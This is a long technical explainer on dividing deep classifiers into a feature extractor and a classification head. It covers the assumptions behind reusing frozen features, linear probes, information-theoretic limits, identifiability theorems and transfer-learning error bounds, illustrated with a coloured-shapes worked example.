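# Splitting a deep classifier into a feature extractor and a classification head: what the split assumes and when it fails

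## The two parts of a classifier and the five assumptions behind the split

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Each layer turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another, and the last layer produces one score per class. Engineers usually divide the network into a feature extractor and a classification head. The feature extractor is every layer up to some point and turns the input into a vector, which the head turns into class scores. In the standard account, given in the *Representation Learning* chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), the last layer is typically a linear classifier and the other layers learn to supply its input.

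People rely on this description in practice. A team with a few hundred labelled images can take the extractor from a network that someone else trained on millions, and train only a new head. If a classifier has come to depend on a misleading cue, its owners may keep the extractor fixed and refit the head. Researchers who want to know why a network chose a class often look at the vector that the extractor passes to the head. These uses assume more than that a network has layers, and the additional assumptions are sometimes false.

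### Notation and one worked input

Write x for the input, f for the extractor and g for the head. The extractor produces a vector z = f(x), which goes by the names representation, latent vector and features. The whole classifier is

h(x) = g(f(x)).

*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) uses the same letters. In that paper, f maps an input of d numbers to a vector of p numbers, and g maps that vector to k scores, one per class. Usually f ends at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, and g is a single linear layer that computes the logits, or raw class scores, as Wz + b. Here z is the output of f, the matrix W has one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of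 all the results.

Suppose a network sorts pictures of coloured shapes into triangles and circles. Its extractor reduces the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture to two. The first is 1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle, and the second is 1 for red and −1 for blue, so a red triangle gives z = (1, 1). The head has the row (2, 0) for triangles, the row (−2, 0) for circles, and b = (0, 0). The triangle logit is 2×1 + 0×1 = 2 and the circle logit is −2. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁻² about 0.14, the softmax gives the triangle a probability of 7.39/7.52, or 98%. A blue triangle gives z = (1, −1) and the same logits, because both rows put a weight of 0 on the second number. The head therefore ignores the colour, although the vector contains it.

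### Reusing an extractor

An extractor is trained on a source task, usually with plenty of labelled data, and reused on a target task, for which labels are often scarce. In the formal version of Galanti and colleagues, training on a source problem with l classes produces f and a source head. The target problem has its own k classes, so the source head no longer fits. Reusing f means dropping that head, computing f(x) for each of the n labelled target examples, and training a new g on the resulting vectors and their labels. The hope is that the label is easier to predict from f(x) than from x, so that a small n is enough.

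While the new head trains, the weights of f stay fixed, and practitioners call the extractor's output frozen features. A linear classifier trained on frozen features to test what they contain is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Each probe is a linear layer plus a softmax, and training it doesn't change the network. The training problem is convex, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A linear probe is mathematically the same as a new linear head, but its purpose is to measure the features rather than to classify.

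The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual protocol. Researchers train the extractor on a large collection of images, fit the probe on the training images of a second collection, and score it on held-out images from that second collection. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal images, follows this pattern. Every frozen extractor gets the same logistic regression, wᵀz + b followed by a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax. According to the benchmark's documentation, other probe settings could change the scores and reorder models with similar scores.

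Fine-tuning, the alternative to freezing, continues gradient descent on the head and all the weights of f, starting from their pretrained values, so the extractor becomes a different function.

### How off-the-shelf features became routine

Until about 2012, most image recognition systems used features that engineers designed by hand, many of them built from local brightness gradients. Then a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Few other tasks had that much data. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tested whether the winning network's internal activations would be useful for other tasks. They trained a copy of the network, froze its weights, and fitted linear classifiers to the activations of its late layers.

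On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, this reached 86.9% with 30 training images per class, against 84.3% for a method that combined five kinds of hand-made feature. On SUN-397, where the task is to classify scenes, it reached 40.9% against 38.0%. Donahue and colleagues released the code and the weights so that others could extract the features without training a large network. They noted that the same architecture with random weights did about as well as traditional hand-designed features, so some of the performance came from the architecture and didn't depend on training on a source task.

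Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested the idea on tasks progressively further from ImageNet. They trained a linear support vector machine on a vector of 4,096 numbers from OverFeat, a public ImageNet network. On the Pascal VOC 2007 object test, its mean average precision was 73.9, against 71.1 for the best earlier method in their comparison. It scored below the best hand-built systems on indoor scenes (58.4% against 64.0%) and flowers (74.7% against 80.7%). Adding cropped and rotated copies of the training images and applying a simple rescaling to the features raised its scores on these two tasks to 69.0% and 86.8%. Razavian and colleagues concluded that deep features should be the "primary candidate" for most visual recognition tasks.

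In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter model without human labels and kept it frozen for every later task. With that one extractor, they beat specialised, fine-tuned systems at detecting and outlining objects. *MoE-ViE* (2026) lists linear-probe accuracies of 86.4% to 88.9% on ImageNet for five recent extractors. The network behind DeCAF, trained end to end on ImageNet labels, reached 57.1%.

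### What the notation does not establish

Any layered network, even one with random weights, can be written as h(x) = g(f(x)). The cut can come after any layer, and f can be the whole network, with g as the identity. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that the two parts have a meaning or use of their own. In practice, the split relies on the further claims that they do and that the extractor f serves other tasks.

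Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, similarly distinguish structural decomposition, which divides a model along its architecture, from semantic decomposition, which preserves its behaviour. They divide networks into smaller ones for groups of classes rather than into an extractor and a head, but their warning applies here too. A divided model can match the original's test accuracy and still behave differently near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input flips the predicted class. In their experiments, language models mostly kept their behaviour near the boundary, while vision models often did not.

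The coloured shapes show why good performance on the source task cannot settle the substantive claim. Suppose red triangles, blue triangles, red circles and blue circles are equally common, so that shape and colour are independent. The source task is to name the shape and the target task is to name the colour. Extractor A, from the worked example, encodes the shape in its first number and the colour in its second. Extractor B encodes the shape in the same way, but its second number is always 0. With the head given above, both produce identical logits for every picture, so they have the same accuracy and loss on any source test set.

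On A's features, a linear colour head with the weights (0, 1) is always right. On B's features, no colour head can do better than 50%, because B gives a red triangle and a blue triangle the same vector, (1, 0), so any head must give them the same answer. This result depends on shape and colour being independent. If 80% of triangles were red and 80% of circles blue, a colour head on B could score 80% by guessing the colour from the shape, and B would look reusable.

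Trained networks fall between the two extremes. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, rendered ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, trained networks to name one attribute, and then fitted linear decoders to the frozen upper layers. When the attributes were uncorrelated in the training set, the attribute the network was trained to name became easier to decode than before training, unless it was already at ceiling. The others became harder to decode but stayed above the chance level of 14.3%. Training for shape therefore removes some of the colour information, and the source score does not measure how much.

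### The five assumptions

Reuse, refitting and interpretation rest on five assumptions:

1. Cut: one known layer is the right boundary between extractor and head.
2. Content: z keeps the information that the target task needs.
3. Readout: a simple head, usually a linear one, can extract that information.
4. Stability: the features mean the same on new data as they did on the training data.
5. Independence: one can retrain or interpret the head while holding the extractor fixed.

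Early experiments cast doubt on Cut. Donahue and colleagues got their best Caltech-101 result from the second-to-last hidden layer. The last hidden layer was one or two points worse, and the third-to-last was far worse. Razavian and colleagues also took their feature vector from a layer before the last hidden one. Yosinski and colleagues measured reuse layer by layer in 2014 and found that features change from general to task-specific over several layers.

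Extractor B violates the Content assumption, and no head can repair that. The textbook chapter *Representation Learning* gives an example from robotics in which a network trained to compress and reconstruct camera images left out a ping-pong ball that the robot had to handle, because so few pixels depended on it. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) describes a similar loss in five frozen models. The study also included a network fine-tuned end to end on the same images, to check that the pixels contained the signal.

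Readout can fail even when Content holds. For example, an extractor C might again output the shape as its first number, but output the product of shape and colour as its second. Red triangles and blue circles then have a second number of 1, and the other two kinds have −1. Multiplying the two numbers recovers the colour exactly, but a linear head can draw only a straight boundary, so it gets the colour right for at most three of the four kinds. Alain and Bengio make the same point by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw code of the picture file. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognise the lion in time to react only from the picture.

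A failed linear probe therefore does not show whether Content or Readout is at fault, so the natural next step is to try a stronger one. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) did this with frozen DINOv3 features in a test of physical measurement. The linear probe made large errors on the most intense cases, and the errors remained when a two-layer network and then a small transformer replaced it, which points to a problem in the features themselves. But a probe with enough capacity may learn the task on its own and so reveal little about the features, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Even a successful linear probe is weaker evidence than it looks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that any sufficiently rich set of features, including a random one, permits an accurate linear probe in the limit.

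Stability concerns whether the link between the features and the label stays the same on new data. Suppose every triangle in the training set is red and every circle is blue. A classifier whose extractor records only colour can label all of these shapes correctly, but it will mistake a blue triangle for a circle. The extractor still records colour correctly, but colour no longer indicates shape. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) gives a more natural example, in which a classifier tells birds from cars by the sky behind the birds and the ground beneath the cars.

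Training shapes the feature extractor and the head together, which is the obvious objection to Independence. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of MIT course notes, calls the features and the final weights coupled for this reason. This coupling does not rule out refitting the head afterwards. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) checks this directly for federated averaging, in which many devices train copies of a network on their own dissimilar data and a server averages the weights. It freezes the averaged network, trains a new probe on the penultimate layer, and compares the probe with the network's own head. If the probe succeeds where the head fails, the class information is still in z and the head is at fault. A second test refits the head alone on 200 images.

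Fine-tuning the extractor can also reduce accuracy. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on ten datasets with a distribution shift, meaning that the later data differ from the training data. Fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on data like the training data, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but 59% on the shifted data, compared with 66%. It had changed the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, and the head had adapted to the changed features. The result depends on good pretrained features and a large shift; with weaker features or a very small shift, fine-tuning could be more accurate on the new data as well.

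Interpretation requires a stronger form of Independence than retraining does. In the worked example, the row (2, 0) for triangles means that shape counts and colour does not, but only because the first number in z measures shape and the second measures colour. A refitted head can be accurate whatever the numbers in z stand for, but an explanation that cites the head's weights depends on knowing what those numbers stand for.

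## What mathematics says about the split itself

### Two splits that always work

The simplest splits put the whole network in either f or the head. In the one already mentioned, f is the whole network and the head only copies z. In the other, f copies its input, so that f(x) = x, and the head is the whole network. Both satisfy h(x) = g(f(x)) exactly, but neither is useful for a new task. The first reduces a photograph to a label such as "triangle", which leaves out almost everything another task might need, and the second returns the photograph unchanged.

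Fixing the cut at one intermediate layer still doesn't make the split unique. If φ is any invertible function on the vectors z, then an extractor that outputs φ(f(x)) and a head that undoes φ before applying g together compute the same h. There are infinitely many such functions, so infinitely many pairs of extractor and head form the same classifier, and testing its inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them.

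A useful definition must therefore require more than the right output. Lee and colleagues' formal test for semantic decomposition, the kind that preserves behaviour, requires the recombined parts to agree with the original network on inputs near its decision boundary, up to a small rate of disagreement. The parts must also overlap little there, and each must be clearly smaller than the original. The size and overlap conditions rule out a copy of the whole network as a "part", while the agreement condition rules out small, distinct parts that classify wrongly. An extractor f and a head g automatically agree with the original network h when recombined, so any substantive claim about the split has to concern what f keeps and how simple g can be.

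### What the representation can hold

Information theory gives the Content assumption an exact form. The mutual information I(a; b) is the average number of bits by which learning a reduces uncertainty about b. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) calls a representation z sufficient for a label y if I(z; y) = I(x; y), so z keeps all the information x has about y. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient one has a smaller I(x; z), so it keeps as little as possible about the rest of the input. Because f computes z from x alone, the data-processing inequality gives I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y). Later layers can lose information about y but cannot regain it, which is why no head could repair extractor B.

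In the coloured-shapes example, shape and colour are independent and evenly distributed, so each is worth 1 bit. Extractor A outputs (shape, colour), which carries 1 bit about the colour. Extractor B outputs (shape, 0), which leaves the colour at 50:50 and so carries 0 bits about it. Both carry the full 1 bit about the shape, so both are sufficient for the source task. If 80% of triangles were red and 80% of circles blue, B would carry about 0.28 bits about the colour, which explains its 80% accuracy on the colour task.

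Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, because the raw input always meets it. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives copying the input as the trivial case, which extracts nothing. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) makes the same objection in neuroscience, where the aim is to find which groups of neurons represent a quantity, and proposes requiring minimality as well.

However, minimality is undesirable when the extractor will be reused. B is minimal for the shape task because its vector holds 1 bit, exactly what the task needs. A holds 2 bits, and the extra bit, which the shape task doesn't need, makes the colour task possible. Achille and Soatto call a variable such as colour a nuisance for the shape task because it affects the picture but is independent of the label. They proved that a sufficient z holds at most I(z; x) − I(x; y) bits about any nuisance. This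 limit is 2 − 1 = 1 bit for A and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for B, and both extractors reach it. When the input determines the label, a sufficient representation is as insensitive as possible to nuisances if and only if it is minimal.

Achille and Soatto regard insensitivity to nuisances such as colour as a virtue, because a head that classifies shape and never receives the colour can't learn to rely on a chance link between the two in the training data. They are right for a network with one task, but a nuisance for one task can matter for another, so a network that comes closer to their ideal for the source task becomes a worse starting point for some target tasks. They also proved that, in a chain of layers whose last layer is still sufficient for the task, the last layer is the least sensitive to nuisances. Engineers usually split the network at that layer.

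### What a linear head can read

The data-processing inequality limits every head, but a linear head has a further limit, which extractor C illustrated. The proof is easiest to follow on the XOR ("exclusive or") task, where the label depends on whether the two numbers in A's vector agree. They agree for red triangles, (1, 1), and blue circles, (−1, −1), and differ for blue triangles, (1, −1), and red circles, (−1, 1). The vector determines the label, so it carries the full 1 bit of information about it.

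Suppose a linear head's score, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b, were positive when z₁ and z₂ agree and negative when they differ. For red triangles and blue circles, this means w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding the two gives b > 0. For blue triangles and red circles, it means w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which gives b < 0. No b satisfies both, so the head gets at least one of the four kinds wrong. With w = (1, 1) and b = −1, it gets only one wrong.

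*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure for such cases, which counts only the information that a reader of limited ability can extract. Its example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but which nobody can use without the key. Suppose the task is XOR and the reader is limited to linear heads. The margin of each of the four kinds of picture is its score, with the sign flipped if the score should be negative. The four margins add up to zero for every choice of w and b. The usual training loss is a convex function of the margin, so its average over the four kinds is at least its value at a margin of zero, which is 1 bit. The linear head with the lowest loss therefore assigns 50% to every picture, and the usable information is 0 bits out of 1.

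Computation can increase the amount of usable information. Extractor C outputs (shape, shape × colour), so a linear head can read the XOR label directly from the second number. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* describes this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, says there is no violation because a feature can only make existing information easier to use. The two agree on the facts. The inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information, which is a different quantity.

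| Extractor | z | Bits about shape | Bits about colour | Best linear head, colour | Best linear head, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (shape, colour) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| B | (shape, 0) | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| C | (shape, shape × colour) | 1 | 1 | 75% | 100% |

Multiplying the second number by the first turns A into C and C into A, so the two hold the same information. But this step is non-linear, and it swaps which task is easy. It therefore makes little sense to call features "linearly readable" without naming the task.

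### Changing the basis changes the weights

An invertible linear step keeps the information and also keeps every task as easy for a linear head as it was. It changes only the weights of that head. For any invertible matrix T,

Wz = (WT⁻¹)(Tz),

so an extractor that outputs Tz, followed by a head with the weights WT⁻¹, produces the same scores as the original pair.

Take a single class score with W = (1, 0) and z = (2, 1). The score is 1×2 + 0×1 = 2. Let T have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that it adds the second feature to the first and leaves the second unchanged. Then Tz = (3, 1), WT⁻¹ = (1, −1), and the score is still 3 − 1 = 2. An analyst would conclude from the original head that the second feature has no influence on this class, and from the changed head that it counts against the class as heavily as the first feature counts for it, although the classifier is the same. The second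 feature is the same in both versions, and its weight changed only because the first feature changed. A head weight describes a feature's effect with the other features held constant, so it has no fixed meaning until those other features are specified.

The ambiguity matters for explaining a head rather than for retraining one, since a new linear head can reach the same accuracy on Tz as on z. (A trainer who penalises large weights may get somewhat different heads, because T changes the size of the weights that a given solution needs.)

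### Directions that the head ignores

A head may also leave part of z unused. ResNet-50, a common image network, passes 2,048 features to a head for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, because adding the same constant to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The 1,000 scores have 999 independent differences, each a linear function of z, so z can move along at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 independent directions without changing any probability. For the same reason, moving z along the colour direction in the worked example does not change the shape head's probabilities.

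*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective complexity as the number of feature dimensions that affect its predictions, given both the directions in which the features vary and the directions the head uses. If the features vary only along the first two of three axes, and the head uses only the first and third, then only the first axis affects predictions and the effective complexity is 1. The paper proves that two models make identical predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and an invertible linear map connects the parts that affect predictions. The models may have different numbers of features, and their other parts may differ freely.

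Only measurement can then show what the 1,049 ignored directions contain. They may hold the colour, as in extractor A, or almost nothing, as in extractor B. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in training, which would leave little variation in these directions.

### When equal predictions force equal features

With enough classes, the predictions do pin down the features. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered two networks that both produce p features and end in a softmax. Write w_y for the first network's head weights for class y, and mark everything in the second network with a prime. The theorem has two conditions:

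1. The networks assign the same probability to every class for every input.
2. One can pick p pairs of classes (a, b) for which the p difference vectors w_a − w_b are linearly independent, and the same holds for w′_a − w′_b. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition.

Under these conditions there is one invertible matrix T with f′(x) = T f(x) for every input x.

The proof is short. Equal probabilities mean equal ratios between the probabilities of classes a and b. The softmax denominators cancel in each ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

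(w_a − w_b) · f(x) = (w′_a − w′_b) · f′(x).

If we write this equation for each of the p pairs and collect the difference vectors as the columns of matrices L and L′, we get Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). The diversity condition makes L′ᵀ invertible, so f′(x) = Tf(x), where T = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the matrix in the theorem.

The theorem requires p independent differences, which takes at least p + 1 classes. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so it would need 2,049 classes, but ImageNet has 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the standard example of a reusable image extractor. Language models easily meet the condition. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and has far fewer features.

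Extractors A and B show what goes wrong without diversity. They have two features and two classes, one class fewer than the minimum. They make identical predictions, but no invertible matrix turns (shape, 0) into (shape, colour). Suppose the source task instead had four classes, one for each combination of shape and colour, with head rows (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). The differences between these rows span both dimensions, so any other two-feature network with the same probabilities must encode shape and colour in a way that lets a linear map recover both. The four-class task would therefore guarantee Content, which the two-class task does not.

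Roeder and colleagues also tested how closely trained networks match the theorem's prediction. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that best align two sets of vectors. The mean correlation is 1 if the sets are linear transformations of each other and 0 if they are unrelated. In a simulation with 18 classes and two features, designed to meet the theorem's conditions, two networks with different random starting weights reached a mean correlation close to 1 after about 4,000 training steps. On small photographs, similarity rose with more training, more data and wider networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last hidden layers agreed much better than three earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Stitching, in which researchers join the front of one trained network to the back of another, also relies on this agreement.

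### Recovering the true factors

The theorem compares two networks with each other, so both could mix shape and colour in the same way and still satisfy it. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability. Features are statistically identifiable if repeated training yields the same features up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if they match the hidden factors that generated the data.

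*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, ordinary supervised classification gives an extractor f whose features f(x) are a linear function of the hidden factors behind the input x, such as an object's size and position. The proof assumes that these factors form a vector u of length 1 with d entries. Each class c has a centre v_c, also of length 1, and all classes are equally common. Within a class, u scatters around the centre with a density proportional to e raised to the power κ(v_c · u), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. A continuous function maps each u to a different input x. The centres must be spread out enough to pin down all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes. The result holds when a continuous extractor with d features and a linear head together reach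 the global minimum of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

The argument is close to the one above, with the true data-generating process in place of the second network. At the global minimum, the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. By Bayes' rule, the log of the true probability ratio between classes a and b is κ(v_a − v_b) · u, which is linear in u. The network's log ratio is linear in f(x). Since the two log ratios are equal, one can solve for f(x) in terms of u given enough pairs of classes.

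If this described real data, training on class labels alone would preserve every factor, including those that vary within a class, and a linear head could read them all, so Content and Readout would both hold. The result depends on the classes overlapping. The density is positive everywhere on the sphere, so every input has some chance of belonging to every class, and the exact probabilities determine where u lies. Most labelled photographs don't provide this information, because their class is nearly certain. In the coloured-shapes task, the picture determines the label, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the features can lose the colour, as they do in extractor B.

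In simulations that met the assumptions, with five factors and 100 classes, Reizinger and colleagues recovered the factors from the features by linear regression with an R² of about 99.8%. R² fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors but much tighter classes (κ = 50 instead of 10). Replacing the assumed distribution of the scatter with a normal distribution made little difference (99.6%), so that assumption need not hold exactly.

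Reizinger and colleagues then trained networks to name the category of rendered objects and decoded other attributes from the 512 features. On the Shapes 3D images, the decoded object size correlated with the true size at 0.99, against 0.21 for a decoder using raw pixels. For one position coordinate in a set of real photographs, the correlation was only 0.71, against 0.44 from pixels. These datasets have fewer than 512 categories, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks. The results show that useful factors can often be recovered even where no proof guarantees it. On ImageNet photographs, linear decoders recovered most human-annotated factors at rates above chance, though brightness was partly readable even from an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that these annotations are probably not the true generating factors, and that some real factors, such as an object's pose,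 don't fit the geometry of a sphere.

### Networks that agree only approximately

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly equal probabilities, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly equal features. The usual measure of the gap between two predicted distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, which is zero when the distributions are equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings one network's features close to the other's.

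Nielsen and colleagues start from a network in which all the classes' weight vectors have the same length ρ and each input's feature vector is closest in direction to one of them. They then build a second network by shuffling the weight vectors among the classes and moving each cluster of features along with its class. Both networks predict the same class for every input, but the classes have different neighbours in the second. As ρ grows, the predicted class's probability approaches 1 in both networks, so the change of neighbours affects the predictions less and less. When they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the networks' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their features never rose above 0.001. Two networks can therefore both get arbitrarily close to zero cross-entropy loss on a dataset with one label per input and still have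 unrelated features.

They looked for the same effect in two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the truck cluster lay between the clusters for cars and ships, and in the other it lay between those for cars and horses. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the networks' features was only 0.55. Their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Each network had only two features, which forces the clusters into a ring and makes them easy to reorder. In a separate synthetic task, wider networks learned more similar features.

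Other measures of closeness do control the features. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues use the root mean squared difference between the two networks' logits, after centring the logits for each input. They prove that when this distance is small, the two networks' features have a high canonical correlation, and a concept that a linear probe can read from one network is nearly as readable from the other. These guarantees again assume more classes than features.

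A small KL divergence bounds the logit distance too, but so loosely that the guarantee has little practical value. If every probability is at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 1,000 classes, τ can't exceed 0.001, so the factor is at least about 190,000. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the squared distance is at most about 1,900.

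The difference matters for distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher with ten features on pictures of birds from 33 classes, so that a linear head could also predict one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. They then trained students to match the teacher's class predictions by KL divergence or by logits.

| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear head |
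|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 92% | 75% |
| Student, squared logit difference | 92% | 72% |

Guessing an attribute at random would succeed about 3% of the time. The KL student classified slightly better than its teacher, but its features were almost useless to a linear head on the attribute task. The experiment doesn't establish whether those features had lost the attribute or still encoded it non-linearly. It shows that class accuracy doesn't indicate whether features can be reused, in trained networks as well as in constructed ones. Logit matching also has a drawback, because the student copies the teacher's scores even for very unlikely classes, and those scores may be noise.

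All of these results concern the last layer before the scores. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to earlier cuts, where the rest of the network is non-linear. If the network's outputs are identifiable, the features at the cut are the same in every optimal network up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error ε. This error is 0 if the layers after the cut preserve distances exactly, and proportional to √(2L + L²) if they stretch or shrink distances by up to a factor of 1 + L. At L = 0.1, the square root is already 0.46. Nelson and colleagues concede that the condition on distances is hard to test. It also fits classifiers poorly, because a classification head is meant to ignore some differences between feature vectors, and a head that gives the same scores to two nearby but different vectors violates the condition for every finite L.

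Their work partly resolves the ambiguity of the basis. They first rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated with equal variance, then apply independent component analysis, which searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. They proved that, up to an error, this leaves only the order and signs of the features undetermined. On a model for cell microscopy, the procedure separated biological differences from artefacts of the laboratory batch and improved results on new data. In the coloured-shapes example, it would recover shape and colour from any linear mixture of them, since the two are independent. If 80% of triangles were red, it could not recover them, because shape and colour would be correlated and the procedure always produces uncorrelated outputs.

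### From ideal optima to trained networks

The identifiability theorems apply to networks at an exact optimum or with exactly equal predictions. When each training input has one label, a network can't reach a minimum of cross-entropy, because the loss keeps falling towards zero as the logits grow. The 2025 construction of Nielsen and colleagues uses growing logits to hide differences between features, so a lower training loss needn't bring a network closer to meeting the theorems' conditions. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that a result like that of Reizinger and colleagues may not guarantee similar features in practice without further assumptions.

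Trained networks nevertheless resemble one another more than these bounds require, as the tests on GPT-2 showed. Something besides the loss function must be responsible, possibly the training process, which may not treat every invertible matrix T alike as the algebra does. Nielsen and colleagues cite an argument by Kornblith and colleagues that only rotations and reflections of the features leave the behavior of gradient descent unchanged, and that the relative sizes of activations matter for the task. If so, training would be more likely to produce some of the equivalent splits than others. Until somebody proves which ones, the similarity of trained networks remains an experimental finding that might not extend to untested architectures or datasets.

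The data-processing inequality, the XOR bound, the change of basis and the count of ignored directions limit the split for every network at every stage of training, not only at an optimum. An engineer can use W alone to compute the directions that a given head ignores, but needs data from a new task to find out whether those directions contain anything that task could use.

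## When theory guarantees that features carry over to a new task

The identifiability theorems compare two networks on one task, but reusing an extractor involves two tasks. Good results on one task imply nothing about the other unless something connects them. Most transfer theory connects them by assuming that one extractor f works for every task and that each task has its own head.

### One extractor, many heads

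Suppose there are T source tasks, and the right prediction for task t is g_t(f(x)). Training searches for one f and T heads that minimise the average error over the source tasks. The engineer then reuses that f with a new head for the target task.

A shared f doesn't by itself relate the target task to the source tasks. In 2000 Jonathan Baxter proposed that all of them are drawn at random from one probability distribution over tasks, which he called an environment. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) bounds the error on a new task under this assumption. With T source tasks and n examples per task, the error from learning f typically shrinks like 1/√T and the error from learning the new head like 1/√n.

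The error from learning f therefore depends on the number of tasks and hardly at all on the number of examples in each. Ten source tasks with a million examples each are still only ten draws from the environment. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, point out that for some environments no method can avoid this dependence. But most extractors in use are trained on few source tasks with very many examples, so the assumption that tasks are drawn at random explains little of their success. Du and colleagues replaced that assumption with explicit conditions on the inputs and the heads.

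### The bound for linear features

In their simplest case, the input x is a list of d numbers and the extractor is linear, f(x) = Bᵀx. The matrix B has d rows and k columns, so f reduces d numbers to k features. The label for task t is a number, w_t · f(x) plus random noise with variance σ², where w_t holds the k weights of that task's head. Each source task has n₁ labelled examples and the target task has n₂. The learner fits B and all the heads to the source data by least squares, then freezes B and fits a new head to the target data. On average, its squared error on the target task exceeds the lowest possible error by at most roughly

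σ² × (dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂).

Fitting all d weights to the target data alone gives roughly σ² × d/n₂.

Both formulas compare the number of unknowns with the number of examples. All n₁T source examples help to estimate the dk entries of B, but only the n₂ target examples help to estimate the k weights of the new head.

With d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 50, n₁ = 2,000 and n₂ = 200, the extractor term is 10,000/100,000 = 0.1 and the head term is 10/200 = 0.05, so the excess error is about 0.15σ². Without sharing, the excess error is 1,000/200 = 5σ², and getting it down to 0.15σ² would take about 6,700 target examples. The formulas omit constant factors and a logarithm, so these figures are a comparison of rates, not predictions of error. In the full theorem, the extractor term has an extra factor of at least ln n₁, about 7.6 here, which raises the total from 0.15σ² to at least 0.81σ².

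Even with unlimited source data, the head term of 0.05 would remain. More target examples would shrink that term but not the 0.1 from errors in B, because B stays frozen.

The theorem has several conditions:

- One B is exactly right for every source task and for the target task.
- n₁ is well above d, so a learner could solve each source task alone. In the example, 2,000 against 1,000 is borderline.
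- The source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. If the source variance in some direction is only a fraction c of the target variance, the extractor term grows by a factor of 1/c.
- The source heads cover all k feature directions about equally, and there are at least 2k source tasks.
- The target head points in a random direction, with no direction much more likely than the rest.

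Without the last condition, the bound for one fixed target head becomes k²d/(n₁T) + k²/n₁ + k/n₂ if c = 1. In the example, this is 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.1, seven times the previous bound but still well below 5.

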